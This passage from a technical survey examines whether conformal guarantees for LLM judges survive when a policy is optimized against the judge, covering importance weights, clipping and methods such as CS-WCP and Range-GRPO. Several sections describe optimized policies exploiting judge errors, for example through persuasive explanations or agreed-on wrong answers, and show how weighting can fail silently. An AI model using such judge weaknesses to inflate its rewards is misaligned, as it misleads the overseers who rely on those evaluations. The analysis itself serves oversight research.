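| Pairs, both from best-of-16 | 256 | 7,424 |
| Openers rising from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5 | 4,000 | 116,000 |
| KL penalty with β = 0.05, reward from 0 to 1 | up to 485 million | up to 14 billion |

A realistic judge needs more labels. If its true disagreement rate is 5%, it has a slightly better than even chance of passing with about 100 draws, because the test allows 5 disagreements in 103 draws. If the judge is confident enough to answer on only half of the policy's outputs, the number of labels needed doubles, because only draws above the confidence threshold count.

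A confidence threshold can become vacuous well before the conformal sets do. With 1,000 labels and best-of-64, no conformal set is vacuous at a tolerance of 10%. But rejection sampling leaves only about 16 draws, and even if all 16 are agreements, the certified upper bound on the disagreement rate is 17%, so no threshold can be certified at that tolerance. The selective guarantee needs more data because it must hold for 95% of calibration sets, while conformal coverage only has to hold on average over them.

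Rejection sampling throws away most of the labels, which is sometimes avoidable but mostly isn't in the opener example. Openers make up 20% of the policy's outputs there, so even a judge that is perfect on everything else can disagree with humans on at most half of the openers and still meet the guarantee. Ruling out a higher disagreement rate at 95% confidence takes five labeled openers, with the judge and humans agreeing on all five. Only about 1 in 20,000 labels is for an opener, so finding five takes about 100,000 labels, not far below the 116,000 in the table.

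None of the surviving labels are for off-support outputs, so the test certifies the disagreement rate only on support. An infinite weight changes a conformal set, but a confidence threshold doesn't depend on the output's weight, so the judge still gives a verdict on an off-support output if it is confident. The developer has to add a separate rule that makes the judge abstain wherever P has no density.

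### Guarantees for a given calibration set

A developer has only one calibration set, so a guarantee that holds on average over possible calibration sets may not hold for theirs. In *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, Pournaderi and Xiang (2024) found on four public datasets that coverage varied more between calibration sets for weighted conformal prediction under a shift than for ordinary conformal prediction without one. They also proved a limit on how far coverage can fall below its target. With weights up to B and n labels, the limit includes the term B√(2 log(4/δ)/n) and another term with an unspecified constant, so a developer can't calculate the limit.

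*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) removed the constant. The method raises the coverage target from 1 − α to 1 − α + γ, with γ large enough that coverage reaches 1 − α for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets. Without this correction, the weighted threshold's coverage fell below 1 − α for about half of the calibration sets in the simulations, as expected for a procedure centered on that target.

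The correction can also make the threshold vacuous. If γ reaches α, the raised target is 100%, so the set has to contain every verdict. For weights up to 4, with α and δ both 5%, keeping γ below α requires about 9,600 labels with the simplest of the new bounds and about 1,100 with a sharper one. The older bound would need about 56,000 even if its unknown constant were zero.

Pournaderi's sharpest bound depends mainly on the average weight over the share α of deployment outputs with the highest weights, and much less on the maximum weight B. In one example, a rare subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and about 1% of the new one. Its weight is about 21, so rejection sampling keeps only 1 label in 21. Yet even if every set for the subgroup missed, total coverage would fall by only about 1 percentage point, well within a tolerance of 5%. The number of labels needed therefore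 depends largely on the average weight over the 5% of deployment outputs with the highest weights, which is 5.2.

In simulations of this kind, Pournaderi compared the widths of the intervals each method certified at 5% tolerance and 95% confidence. The table gives the median extra width over uncorrected weighted intervals, using the best unclipped version of the new correction.

| Shift | Labels | Rejection sampling | New correction |
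|---|---|---|---|
| Rare subgroup, weight 21 | 2,000 | 37% | 19% |
| Rare subgroup, weight 21 | 20,000 | 8% | 5% |
| Rare subgroup, weight 51 | 2,000 | vacuous in most runs | 37% |
| Smooth shift, weights up to 4 | 2,000 | 10% | 13% |

The last row is closer to best-of-N, where high weights are common among the new outputs. For best-of-16, the average weight over the top 10% of selected outputs is 15.2, almost the maximum of 16. With 1,000 labels, a tolerance of 10% and 95% confidence, the basic version of the new correction raises the target from 90% to 99.98%, which puts the threshold near the highest calibration score. Rejection sampling gives a more useful threshold here because it keeps about 62 labels and allows 2 misses. The sharper bound helps most when the policy rarely produces heavily weighted outputs, but optimization tends to make them common.

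Pournaderi proved that, for any rule that sets a single threshold, some distribution of scores makes coverage miss its target by an amount proportional to √(α(1 − α) · E_P[w²]/n), with probability at least one quarter. Since n/E_P[w²] is the large-sample ESS, a low ESS limits the coverage accuracy that any such rule can guarantee. A later paper, *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026), covers the case where the mean squared weight is infinite and the coverage error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

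A KL penalty can produce this case. Suppose high rewards have an exponential tail under P, with probabilities that fall like exp(−cr). The weight is proportional to exp(r/β), so the probability of a weight above t falls like t^(−cβ). The mean weight is finite when cβ > 1, but the mean squared weight is finite only when cβ > 2. At cβ = 1.5, the paper's result gives an error that shrinks like n^(−1/3), if scores and weights are unrelated among the most extreme weights. Halving the error then takes eight times as many labels instead of four times as many.

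### Adding a minimum answer rate

A selective guarantee alone sets no minimum answer rate, so Liu and colleagues also require a guaranteed answer rate of at least g on the new distribution. Their procedure must either certify both the disagreement rate and the answer rate or certify nothing.

The second promise sets a limit on how much off-support mass the developer can tolerate. With no information about off-support outputs, the developer must assume that every verdict on them could be wrong. If the judge answers on a share g of outputs, at most αg of all outputs can carry a wrong verdict, so at least (1 − α)g must come from the support. Certification is therefore impossible when

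s > 1 − (1 − α)g.

With α = 10% and g = 60%, the limit on s is 46%. With g = 90%, it is 19%, so a judge with an off-support mass of 20% can't be certified even if it makes no errors on support. If the judge disagrees with humans on 5% of on-support outputs and the developer can't tell which, its answer rate at s = 20% can be at most about 84%. It can answer on the whole support, where its errors make up 4% of all outputs, and on off-support outputs that make up another 4.4% of all outputs.

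Within the support, the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between g and the highest answer rate the judge could achieve at the tolerance, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the labels needed. The developer also needs unlabeled outputs from the new policy to verify the answer rate, and their number grows in the same way.

All of this assumes known weights. For unknown weights, the impossibility result of Liu and colleagues holds even for a very mild shift, with every weight between 0.5 and 1.5. Their construction sets both the tolerance and the minimum answer rate at 50%. It divides part of the output space into many small pairs of cells. In each pair, the judge errs more often in one cell than in the other, and one cell has weight 1.5 while the other has weight 0.5. In one family of worlds, the new policy favors the cells with more errors, and no threshold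 meets both requirements. In the other, it favors the cells with fewer errors, and the judge could answer on up to 75% of outputs within the tolerance.

The labels show which cells have more errors, and the unlabeled outputs show which cells have become more common. To distinguish the two families, the developer must see both kinds of data in the same pair of cells. For any sample sizes, some worlds have so many pairs that this almost never happens. A valid procedure must then refuse at least half the time in some worlds where the judge is good enough. Knowing the exact weights removes the difficulty, as does assuming that the weight is constant within each group on a fixed list, such as short answers and long explanations.

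Liu and colleagues then tested several methods on 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 repetitions of each.

| Method | Settings certified | Settings with significant violations |
|---|---|---|
| Joint certificate, exact weights | 583 | 0 |
| Joint certificate, estimated weights | 8 | 0 |
| Certificate without a minimum answer rate | 112 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
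| Estimates taken at face value | 1,024 | 662 |

The third and fourth methods aren't guaranteed to meet both requirements, so their violations don't contradict their theorems. But the violations show what can go wrong if a developer mistakes a weaker guarantee for the stronger one.

The drop from 583 settings to 8 is very large. In one setting, the certificate with exact weights succeeded in every run with about 16,000 samples or more, while the version with estimated weights needed about a million. The two versions also differ in other details, so estimating the weights accounts for at most this 64-fold increase. Estimating the weights also required more samples as the number of groups grew. With about a million samples, the version with estimated weights always succeeded with 4 groups, succeeded 72% of the time with 8, and never succeeded with 16 or more.

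The same simulations show that the weights of the accepted outputs matter for a selective guarantee. Across 640 simulated worlds, the number of labels needed had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the unevenness of those weights. Its correlation with the ESS of the full calibration set was 0.03. The evidence is strongest for one family of simulations and for estimated weights. In a second family, the correlation with the accepted outputs' weights was only 0.50.

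In the example of short and long answers, all 1,000 labels together have an ESS of 500. A strict threshold that accepts only the 800 short answers, each with a weight of 0.5, raises the ESS to 800. Abstaining on the heavily weighted outputs makes the disagreement rate easier to certify, but it lowers the answer rate to 40%, so the procedure must refuse if g exceeds 40%.

Liu and colleagues also tested the certificate on real data, with two language models that answered questions or abstained. The calibration questions came from SQuAD, which uses Wikipedia passages, and the deployment questions from NewsQA, which uses news articles. They required at most 10% wrong answers, an answer rate of at least 60%, and 95% confidence. The procedure issued no certificate in any of the 2,000 runs, 1,000 for each model.

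By itself, this result is weak evidence about the models, since a method that certifies only 8 settings in 1,024 usually refuses anyway. A later check against 4,212 labeled NewsQA questions found that, at an error rate of 10%, Llama-3-8B could have answered only about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 21%. Both are far below 60%, so the refusals were correct. Taking the estimates at face value would have led to certification in 99.9% of the runs with Llama-3-8B, with an actual error rate of 28%.

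### Whether abstention is the right answer

One can reply that a method that abstains is working properly, because a judge ought to abstain when the labels hold too little information about an output. Liu and colleagues treat refusal as a proper result, which should come with a reason so that the developer knows whether more data might help.

For some outputs, a vacuous set is clearly the right result. This is true of the bare openers. With 500 labels and exact weights, the calibration set probably contains no opener, so W is about 400 and the limit is about 44. An opener has a weight of 4,000, so it always gets a vacuous set. The developer can send it to a person, who will see at once that it answers nothing. An unweighted judge might have accepted it, as several judges tested by Zhao and colleagues did.

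However, the same rule would abstain on a good answer of equal weight. Under best-of-200 with 1,000 labels, it returns vacuous sets for about 45% of outputs, even if the judge agrees with humans on every one of them. These are also the highest-scoring outputs, which the developer selected because they seemed best. The rule abstains on them because there are too few labels, whether or not the judge is wrong.

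If the judge abstains more and more as optimization continues, the developer must either collect the new human labels that reweighting was meant to avoid or leave the outputs unjudged. Abstaining is much better than issuing a false certificate, but the weights have not restored the guarantee for those outputs. Regaining a useful answer rate requires something beyond the old labels and their weights.

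The reply also depends on correct weights. An off-support output gets a vacuous set only if the developer assigns it an infinite weight. If the developer assigns it a weight of 3 instead, the procedure treats it like an ordinary long explanation, and the judge gives a verdict with no sign that the guarantee doesn't apply.

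## Estimating the ratio from text

Most of the discussion so far has assumed exact weights. In practice, the developer has to calculate or estimate them.

### When the developer can compute the ratio

If the old policy wrote the calibration outputs and both policies' token probabilities are available, the developer can compute the response factor directly by multiplying the token ratios. If the old policy's sampling settings ruled out one of the tokens, the weight is correctly infinite.

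Even this calculation can be inaccurate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* tested it on a clone of the old policy, for which every weight should have been 1 and the ESS 100% of the labels. The computed weights gave an ESS of 26%. If the errors were lognormal, a typical weight would be too high or too low by a factor of about 3. The paper attributes part of the problem to how model providers implement the calculation.

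Often the ratio can't be calculated directly. People may have written the calibration outputs, or the developer may have collected them from many models without recording which model wrote each one. Some providers don't return the probability of a given text. And no one has a formula for the probability that a user will ask a particular question, so the developer has to estimate the prompt factor from data even when the response factor can be calculated. According to Wang and Goel, the usual approach is to assume a class of candidate ratios and fit one to samples from both distributions, which don't need human verdicts.

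### Two ways to fit the ratio

One method trains a classifier to distinguish old outputs from new ones. Pool m_P outputs from P with m_Q outputs from Q, and let c(x) be the probability that an output x in this pool is new. The odds c(x)/(1 − c(x)) equal m_Q · q(x) divided by m_P · p(x), so

w(x) = (m_P/m_Q) · c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

In the example of short and long answers, a pool of 1,000 old and 1,000 new outputs contains 200 old and 600 new long explanations. A long explanation is therefore new with probability 75%, which gives odds of 3, equal to its true weight. A short answer is new with probability 400/1,200, which gives odds of 0.5, also equal to its true weight.

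The other method fits the ratio by least squares. It looks for a function v that minimizes the average squared error E_P[(v − w)²]. This seems to require knowing w, but expanding the square gives

E_P[v²] − 2E_P[v · w] + E_P[w²].

The last term does not depend on v, and the middle term equals −2E_Q[v] by the importance-weighting identity. The developer can therefore minimize E_P[v²] − 2E_Q[v], using only averages over unlabeled outputs.

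With limited data, both methods overfit, so developers add regularization, a penalty or constraint that keeps the fitted function from taking extreme values. If v is constant within each of several groups, and the penalty is ε times the sum of the squared values, the least-squares solution is

v = (share of the group under Q) / (share of the group under P + ε).

### What an error in the weights costs

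Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, proved that conformal prediction with an estimated ratio ŵ has coverage of at least

1 − α − ½ E_P|ŵ − w|.

If ŵ is scaled to average 1 under P, the estimated weights are exactly right for a distribution Q̂ with density ŵ(x) · p(x), so coverage under Q̂ is at least 1 − α. The probability of a miss under Q differs from that under Q̂ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the average absolute error in the weights under P.

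Suppose the classifier gives long explanations a weight of 2 instead of 3, and short answers 0.75 instead of 0.5. The average error is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, so the guarantee falls from 90% to 70%. The actual loss would probably be much smaller. The estimated weights imply that 40% of new outputs are long, when the true share is 60%. If the judge's set misses the human verdict on 5% of short answers and 20% of long ones, this 20-point error understates the miss rate by only 20% × 15% = 3 points. The bound is more pessimistic because it must also hold for a judge that never misses on one kind of output and always misses on the other.

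The developer cannot calculate the bound because it depends on the true w. The bound also averages the error over calibration outputs, so it omits any error on outputs that P never produces. If a share s of the new outputs lies off support, the distance between Q̂ and Q is ½(E_P|ŵ − w| + s). Since ŵ averages 1 under P and w averages only 1 − s, E_P|ŵ − w| is at least s. The guarantee is therefore at most 1 − α − s, however good the estimate is on the support. With a 90% target and 20% of new outputs off support, the guarantee is at most 70%.

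### A finite number in place of infinity

The true ratio protects against this loss by giving every off-support output an infinite weight, and therefore a set containing every verdict. Lei and Candès's algorithm similarly returns every possible value when the estimated weight is infinite, but an estimated weight rarely is.

In a region where P has no density, the pool contains only new outputs, so an unrestricted classifier would set c to 1, making the odds infinite. In the least-squares objective, only the term E_P[v²] penalizes large v, and no outputs in that region contribute to it, so raising v there always improves the fit. Both methods would correctly drive the weight to infinity, but regularization keeps it finite, at a value that depends heavily on the regularization used.

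Suppose 20% of the new policy's outputs are bare openers that P never produces, and the rest have not changed. The developer has 1,000 labels and uses the group formula with ε = 0.1. The openers get a weight of 0.2/0.1 = 2, and everything else gets 0.8/1.1 ≈ 0.73. The calibration weights add up to 727, so at a tolerance of 10% a set is vacuous only if the new output's weight exceeds 81.

| | True ratio | Regularized estimate |
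|---|---|---|
| Weight of an opener | infinite | 2 |
| Share of total weight at a score of infinity | 100% | 0.3% |
| Set when the judge confidently accepts an opener | both verdicts | "accept" only |
| Overall coverage if the judge confidently accepts every opener | at least 92% | about 72% |

The estimate is wrong, but the developer gets a narrow set that looks like any other, and nothing in the labeled data reveals the error. The average weight of 0.73 instead of 1 might raise suspicion, but the penalty alone would have lowered the average to 0.91 if the policy had not changed.

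The sets for openers would be vacuous only if ε were below about 0.002. With equal numbers of old and new outputs, a classifier would have to predict a probability above 98.9% that an opener is new. A classifier that averages many shallow decision trees may well not predict a probability that high. Whether the judge abstains on these outputs therefore depends on a setting that the developer chose to reduce noise.

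### More features, less overlap

The openers in this example had their own group, but real text does not come sorted into groups. The obvious approach is to describe each output by many features so that unusual ones stand out. This creates a different difficulty, which D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) analyzed for medical and social research in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. They compared treated and untreated people, but the same mathematics applies to new and old outputs.

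Suppose every weight lies between 1/9 and 9, and the pool contains equal numbers of old and new outputs. The probability that any given output is new is then between 10% and 90%, so no classifier can be right more than 90% of the time. The KL divergence between the distributions is at most 0.8 × log 9, or about 1.76 nats. This limit does not depend on the number of features, but the divergence is a sum with one term per feature, each measuring what that feature adds to the ones before it. If the terms average 0.01 nats, the divergence reaches the limit after about 175 features. A small text embedding has 384 coordinates, which at that rate would give 3.84 nats, so some weights would have to fall outside the range of 1/9 to 9.

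This is a property of the two distributions, so more data would not change it. It also means that a very accurate classifier is a bad sign. D'Amour and colleagues show that if the best classifier is right 99% of the time, at most 10% of the pool can have weights between 1/9 and 9. If everything else were dropped, the guarantee would cover only a small and unrepresentative share of outputs.

Using fewer features restores overlap but makes another assumption less plausible. A developer who uses the full text can plausibly assume that human verdicts on a given output stay the same, but one who uses only a few features must assume that verdicts are equally predictable for all outputs that share those features, whichever policy wrote them. D'Amour and colleagues describe the same tension in causal research, where adding variables makes it more plausible that nothing relevant is missing but makes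 overlap harder to satisfy.

They also note that if some summary of the features captures everything that affects the outcome, the two groups need to overlap only in that summary. For a judge, this would be a summary of whatever makes it disagree with humans. Three recent methods can be seen as attempts to find a good enough summary.

### Embeddings

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, consider it infeasible to estimate the ratio from raw text. They convert each prompt into a 384-dimensional embedding and train a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones. They then weight each calibration prompt by the classifier's odds that it is new rather than old.

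They found that the ratio could still become so uneven that the sets contained every answer. To fix this, they replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, so the same threshold applies to every new prompt.

This removes the protection an infinite weight provides. Lin and colleagues prove that the share of weight at infinity is then at most 1/(√ESS + 1). With a tolerance of 10%, that share cannot make a set vacuous once the ESS exceeds 81, however much the new prompt differs from the calibration data. In the earlier example where half of the policy's outputs were off support, the share at infinity would be 1/1,001, the same as if nothing had changed.

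In such cases, the paper's theorem guarantees coverage of only 1 − α minus a gap that depends on how much the score distribution differs between the calibration prompts and the new one. The gap is small if scores change smoothly across the embedding space and the heavily weighted calibration prompts are close to the new prompt. The developer can measure the distances but not the smoothness, because computing scores for new prompts requires correct answers.

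Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models, calibrating on one subject of a multiple-choice benchmark and testing on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Without weights, every model had pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and for several models the median pair fell short. Weighting raised the median for every model, with modestly larger prediction sets, and helped most where coverage had fallen furthest short. This is good evidence that rough weights can help when the subject changes, but weaker evidence that they help with an optimized policy, because the models were answering questions, not judging responses, and the embedding covered only the prompt. If a policy changes while the prompts stay the same, a classifier given only the prompts cannot detect the change and gives every output a weight of 1.

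### Counting groups

Shihab and Afrin's method, CS-WCP, uses a much coarser summary. It sorts outputs into a few fixed groups and assumes the ratio is constant within each. Estimating the ratio then only requires counting, and the method also accounts for uncertainty in the counts.

For each group, CS-WCP computes one confidence interval for the group's share under P, the old distribution, and another for its share under Q, the new one. Dividing the lowest plausible new share by the highest plausible old share gives the smallest plausible weight, and dividing the highest new share by the lowest old share gives the largest. If a group makes up 24 of 120 old outputs and 72 of 120 new ones, the estimated weight is 3, but the 95% intervals for the two shares give a range of about 1.8 to 5.2. The final set contains every verdict that weighted conformal prediction would include for at least one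 combination of plausible weights. If the old sample has no outputs from a group, the largest plausible weight is infinite and the set for that group contains every verdict. CS-WCP therefore detects off-support outputs if the grouping separates them from the others.

Shihab and Afrin prove that coverage is at least 1 − α − δ_w − τ − κ. Here δ_w is the chance that some interval misses the true share, and κ measures changes in the human verdicts themselves. τ measures the shift within groups, as the total variation distance between Q and the distribution that the group weights imply. The developer chooses δ_w but cannot bound τ or κ from unlabeled data.

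They ran two sets of experiments with small open judges of up to about 7 billion parameters. The first set covered the 336 mild transfers described earlier, in which known sources appeared in new proportions. Coverage fell below 90% in 44 of these transfers without weights, 27 with the true weights, and 13 with CS-WCP, whose average set size was 1.74 out of 2.

The general estimators did much worse than counting the known sources, even on this mild shift. Coverage fell short in 28 transfers with counting, 38 with weights from a classifier, 41 with clipped least-squares weights and 42 with a kernel method that matches features of the two samples. Estimating the ratio from text features therefore lost most of the benefit that the true weights could provide.

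Some of CS-WCP's advantage comes from using larger sets. Unweighted sets with a target of 92.5% instead of 90% had the same average size as CS-WCP's, 1.74, and fell short in 16 transfers.

The second series of experiments tested eight judges on every natural change from one of seven kinds of task to another, 336 in all. The correct groups were unknown, so a clustering algorithm divided the items into three groups by their wording. The estimates in the table's last two columns assume that no set of verdicts was empty. Since there are two possible verdicts, an average set size of 1.87 then means that 13% of the sets contained a single verdict, and all the misses must be among those.

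| Method | Average coverage | Transfers below 90% | Average set size | Single verdicts | Single verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, 90% target | 88.2% | 128 | 1.61 | 39% | 30% |
| Classifier weights | 90.0% | 112 | 1.65 | 35% | 29% |
| Group counts | 95.1% | 59 | 1.84 | 16% | 31% |
| CS-WCP | 96.2% | 48 | 1.87 | 13% | 29% |
| Unweighted, 98% target | 97.1% | 31 | 1.88 | 12% | 24% |

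Weighting raised coverage considerably, but almost entirely by making the judges abstain more often. When a judge gave a single verdict, it was wrong about 30% of the time with or without weights. The strongest evidence against weighting is in the last row, where ignoring the shift and setting a 98% coverage target gave sets of about the same size as CS-WCP and fewer shortfalls. A developer would not have known in advance that 98% was the right target, whereas CS-WCP starts from the 90% target. Still, the result suggests that the estimated ratios did little more than make the judges more cautious.

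### Shifts within a group

A group weight is the same for every output in the group, but optimization rewards individual outputs according to the judge's score. Under the optimal policy for a KL penalty with β = 0.1, if the judge scores one response 0.22 higher than another to the same prompt, the first has about nine times the weight of the second, even if both belong to the same group. The responses that gain weight include those that the judge overrates.

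Return to the short and long answers, and suppose that the long explanations include a few persuasive ones that often mislead the judge.

| | Short answers | Plain explanations | Persuasive explanations | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in calibration (P) | 80% | 18% | 2% | 100% |
| Share in deployment (Q) | 40% | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| Disagreement with humans | 5% | 15% | 65% | 8% under P, 26% under Q |
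| Weight from two groups (short and long) | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | |
| True weight | 0.5 | 1.7 | 15 | |

With only two groups, this looks identical to the original example, so the weighted estimate for deployment is again 14%, but the true rate is 26%. In Shihab and Afrin's bound, τ is 24%, the difference between the actual share of new outputs that are persuasive (30%) and the share implied by the group weights (6%).

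Splitting the long explanations into plain and persuasive ones would fix the estimate here. The 1,000 labels include about 20 persuasive explanations, with 13 disagreements, and a weight of 15 would give them enough influence on the estimate. The ESS would fall from 500 to 192, so the correct analysis would look less precise than the wrong one. But the developer would need to know which distinction matters, and the best evidence would be human verdicts on the new outputs.

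If P contained no persuasive explanations, splitting the group would not help. The estimate from two groups would be only 11%, because the remaining long explanations are easier to judge. The persuasive ones would still have a finite weight of 3, because they share a group with the plain explanations. Here the grouping, rather than a penalty, causes the silent failure.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* gives a real example of how outputs with the same summary can differ. The summary was the judge's score, and the method used one policy's responses to learn how scores map to trusted labels, which came from GPT-5. The mapping remained accurate on average for a clone of that policy, a more expensive model and a policy with a different prompt. For a policy deliberately made unhelpful, labels averaged 0.31 lower than the mapping predicted, so the same score indicated a worse response. No one had optimized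 this policy against the judge, so the example shows that the mapping can become inaccurate, but not how often training makes it so.

### A few facts about each judgment

The most promising summaries describe what makes judging difficult rather than what a text looks like. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* that the full text contains too much information unrelated to the judge's errors. Their method, Robust Weighted Conformal Inference (RoWCI), converts each input into a structured state meant to explain those errors and estimates the ratio from these states. They prove that this recovers the target coverage in the space of states. In their experiments, RoWCI's coverage was closer to the target than that of other calibration methods when the evaluated model, the response policy or the topic changed.

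*Range-GRPO*, published in October 2026 by an overlapping team, applies RoWCI while a policy is being trained, which makes it the best available counterexample to the claim that reweighting cannot keep up with optimization. A judge with 4 billion parameters gives each response five marks of 0, 0.5 or 1:

- whether the judge can verify the answer independently;
- whether the reasoning supports the answer;
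- whether the response meets the requirements of the task;
- how many of the other seven responses to the same prompt give the same answer;
- whether that answer has more support than any alternative.

There are only 3^5 = 243 possible states, so two policies that never write the same text can easily produce the same states. At every update on unlabeled prompts, a classifier compares states from the current policy with the original states to produce new weights. Each response then gets an interval for its reward, and training compares these intervals in pairs.

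A 7-billion-parameter model learned from 1,024 labeled mathematics prompts and 1,024 unlabeled prompts from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many subjects. It averaged 56.6% accuracy outside mathematics, compared with 52.9% for the best competing method that used the same labels and 57.8% for training with labels on all the prompts. The two sets of prompts barely overlap in raw text. The result comes from a single training run, but it is evidence that judgments calibrated on one kind of task can be useful on another.

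It is not evidence about coverage, which *Range-GRPO* reports only for a simpler task. In that task, GPT-2 chose one of ten words, and its reward depended on a hidden ranking. The intervals covered the true reward 93% of the time on average over training, above the 90% target, and their average width was 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the policy could choose any of the ten words from the start. The trained policy chose the best word 39% of the time, so if it began by choosing at random, it became about four times as likely to choose that word. This shift is similar to that of the short and long answers, and far below the weight of 4,000 that rare openers reached in an earlier example. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of reweighting, since all methods in the word task used the same weighted intervals.

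In the main experiment, the calibration responses came from the policy after ten epochs of labeled training, so the weights had to account only for drift over the last five. *Range-GRPO* assumes that the current policy produces only states that appear in the original data, and that rewards for a given state remain about the same. It does not test either assumption on outputs far from the calibration data.

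If the first assumption failed, the intervals might not show it. The method caps the estimated weights at their 95th percentile. With 768 calibration responses, about 38 have a weight at the cap, so the calibration weights add up to at least 38 times the cap. If the cap is set on these weights and also applies to the new response, that response can have at most 1/39 of the combined weight, or 2.6%. A response in an entirely new state would therefore never get a vacuous interval because of its weight. Training also gives more influence to comparisons between narrow intervals, so an interval that is too narrow would do more harm than a wide one.

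Training can break the second assumption. Suppose five of eight responses give the same wrong answer, the other three give the right one, and the judge cannot verify either. The wrong answer gets the top mark for both kinds of agreement, while the right one gets 0.5 and 0. If agreement was a good sign of correctness in the calibration data, the wrong responses get higher predicted rewards and training makes them more common. Agreement then becomes a weaker sign of correctness, even though the state is the same and its weight may have risen only slightly. Detecting this requires correct answers or human verdicts for the new responses.

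## What clipping, constraint, abstention and new labels can do

Weighting cannot help with an output that has no labeled counterpart, and even exact weights help little when a few labels have most of the total weight. A developer facing these problems can clip the weights, constrain the policy, let the judge abstain, or pay for some new labels.

### Clipping the weights

Clipping replaces every weight above a bound B with B, which prevents a rare but severe failure of exact weights. Suppose that 5% of the policy's outputs are bare openers, which P produces once in a million responses. An opener then has a weight of 50,000, and everything else has a weight of 0.95. A sample of 4,000 labels has only a 0.4% chance of including an opener, but if it does, that label carries 93% of the total weight. At a 90% coverage target, its score becomes the threshold for every ordinary output. If the judge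 was very confident about the opener and agreed with the human, the threshold is so low that most prediction sets for ordinary outputs are empty, and coverage could fall to about 5%. Wang and Goel constructed a similar example, in which no reasonable number of labels rules out the bad case.

With B = 10, the opener can no longer dominate, but the clipped weights now represent a policy that hardly ever writes openers. Wang and Goel measure this bias as the average weight that clipping removes:

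Δ = E_P[(w − B)+],

where (w − B)+ is the excess of w over B, or zero if there is none. Here Δ is about 5%. When P covers everything the policy produces, the weights average 1, so Δ also equals 1 − E_P[min(w, B)]. The second form is easy to estimate. The developer averages the clipped weights and subtracts the result from 1.

Wang and Goel compensate for the bias by raising the coverage target from 1 − α to 1 − α + Δ, plus a margin for estimation error. In the example, the target rises from 90% to 95%. This is enough because q(x) is never less than p(x) · min(w(x), B), so a share 1 − Δ of the policy's outputs (95% here) follows exactly the distribution that the clipped weights represent. Even if every set for the other 5% missed, coverage would be at least 0.95 × 95%, or 90.25%.

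If the developer has to estimate the ratio, Wang and Goel recommend clipping during the fit by running the least-squares method only over candidate ratios that never exceed B. This limit prevents the fit from assigning extreme weights where only the new sample has outputs. The number of samples needed then depends on B and the complexity of the candidates, but not on the mean square of the true weights. If the candidates do not include the true ratio, coverage can still fall short by an amount the developer cannot estimate.

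Clipping works best when only a few of the policy's outputs have extreme weights. In one of Wang and Goel's examples, x is uniform between 0 and 1 under P and w(x) = 1/(2√x). The mean squared weight is infinite, but clipping the weights at B introduces a bias of only 1/(4B). Clipping at 10 lowers coverage by 2.5 points and gives 1,000 labels an effective sample size of about 540.

Clipping helps less with optimized policies. Under best-of-16, clipping at 12 uses up 3.6 of the 10 points of tolerance and raises the effective sample size of 1,000 labels only from 121 to 127. In the lognormal example with a divergence of 5 nats, B must be at least about 3,700 to keep the bias below 10%. Only about 1 in 70,000 calibration outputs has a weight that high, so clipping would change nothing in almost every set of 1,000 labels.

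Wang and Goel tested their method on data unrelated to language models, with a coverage target of 80%. In the largest experiment, a classifier identified 182 animal species in photographs from wildlife cameras, and the calibration and test photographs came from different places. Over 30 trials, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of the target on average, while weighted prediction met it with or without clipping. Coverage varied least from trial to trial with clipping, but clipping bounds of 40 and 80 led to significant shortfalls.

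A second experiment used data on crime in US communities and split the communities by racial composition to create shifts. Clipping made coverage more stable for two of the four splits. For a third, coverage fell far short with every method except unclipped weighting and clipping with a high bound, possibly because the candidate ratios did not describe the shift. Wang and Goel do not report whether these runs used the raised target, so the results support clipping more than they support the correction for its bias.

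### Off-support outputs use up the tolerance

Wang and Goel assume that P covers everything the policy produces. Without that assumption, the two expressions for the bias are no longer equal. E_P[(w − B)+] is an average over P, so it omits the off-support outputs. The weights now average 1 − s, which gives

1 − E_P[min(w, B)] = s + E_P[(w − B)+] ≥ s.

Wang and Goel estimate the left side from data. The argument also depends on the left side, because off-support outputs belong to the part of the policy that the clipped weights do not represent. No choice of B can bring the left side below s, since raising B shrinks only the second term on the right.

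The raised target is therefore at least 1 − α + s. At a tolerance α of 10%, an off-support mass s of 3% raises the target to at least 93%. An off-support mass of 10% raises it to 100%, so every set has to contain every verdict.

The clipping correction can be much worse than using exact weights. Suppose 20% of the policy's outputs are openers that P never produces and the rest have not changed. Exact weights make the sets for openers vacuous and leave the others informative. The clipping correction makes all the sets vacuous, including those for the 80% of outputs that the old labels describe well. Wang and Goel suggest that future work might apply the correction only where it is necessary.

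If the off-support mass s is small, the developer can compensate by raising the coverage target. When s is 3% and no weights exceed B, a target of 93% guarantees coverage of at least 0.97 × 93%, or 90.2%, whatever the human verdicts off support. The developer doesn't have to know which outputs are off support, but the higher target makes the sets somewhat larger for all outputs.

The developer needs weights from which s can be estimated. In the earlier example where persuasive explanations shared a group with plain ones, the group weights average 1 even if P contains no persuasive explanations, so the estimated bias is zero and the developer has no reason to raise the target.

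### Capping the policy instead

Clipped weights are exactly right for a policy that produces each output with probability proportional to min(q(x), B · p(x)). A developer could deploy that policy instead of the fully optimized one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing the cap B. The method requires a safe policy whose rate of some undesirable event is already within the tolerance. For a judge, the event could be a disagreement with a human, and the safe policy could be the one that produced the calibration outputs.

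1. Choose a very low cap c, and define the capped policy as min(q, c · p), rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. At the lowest caps, it is the same as the safe policy.
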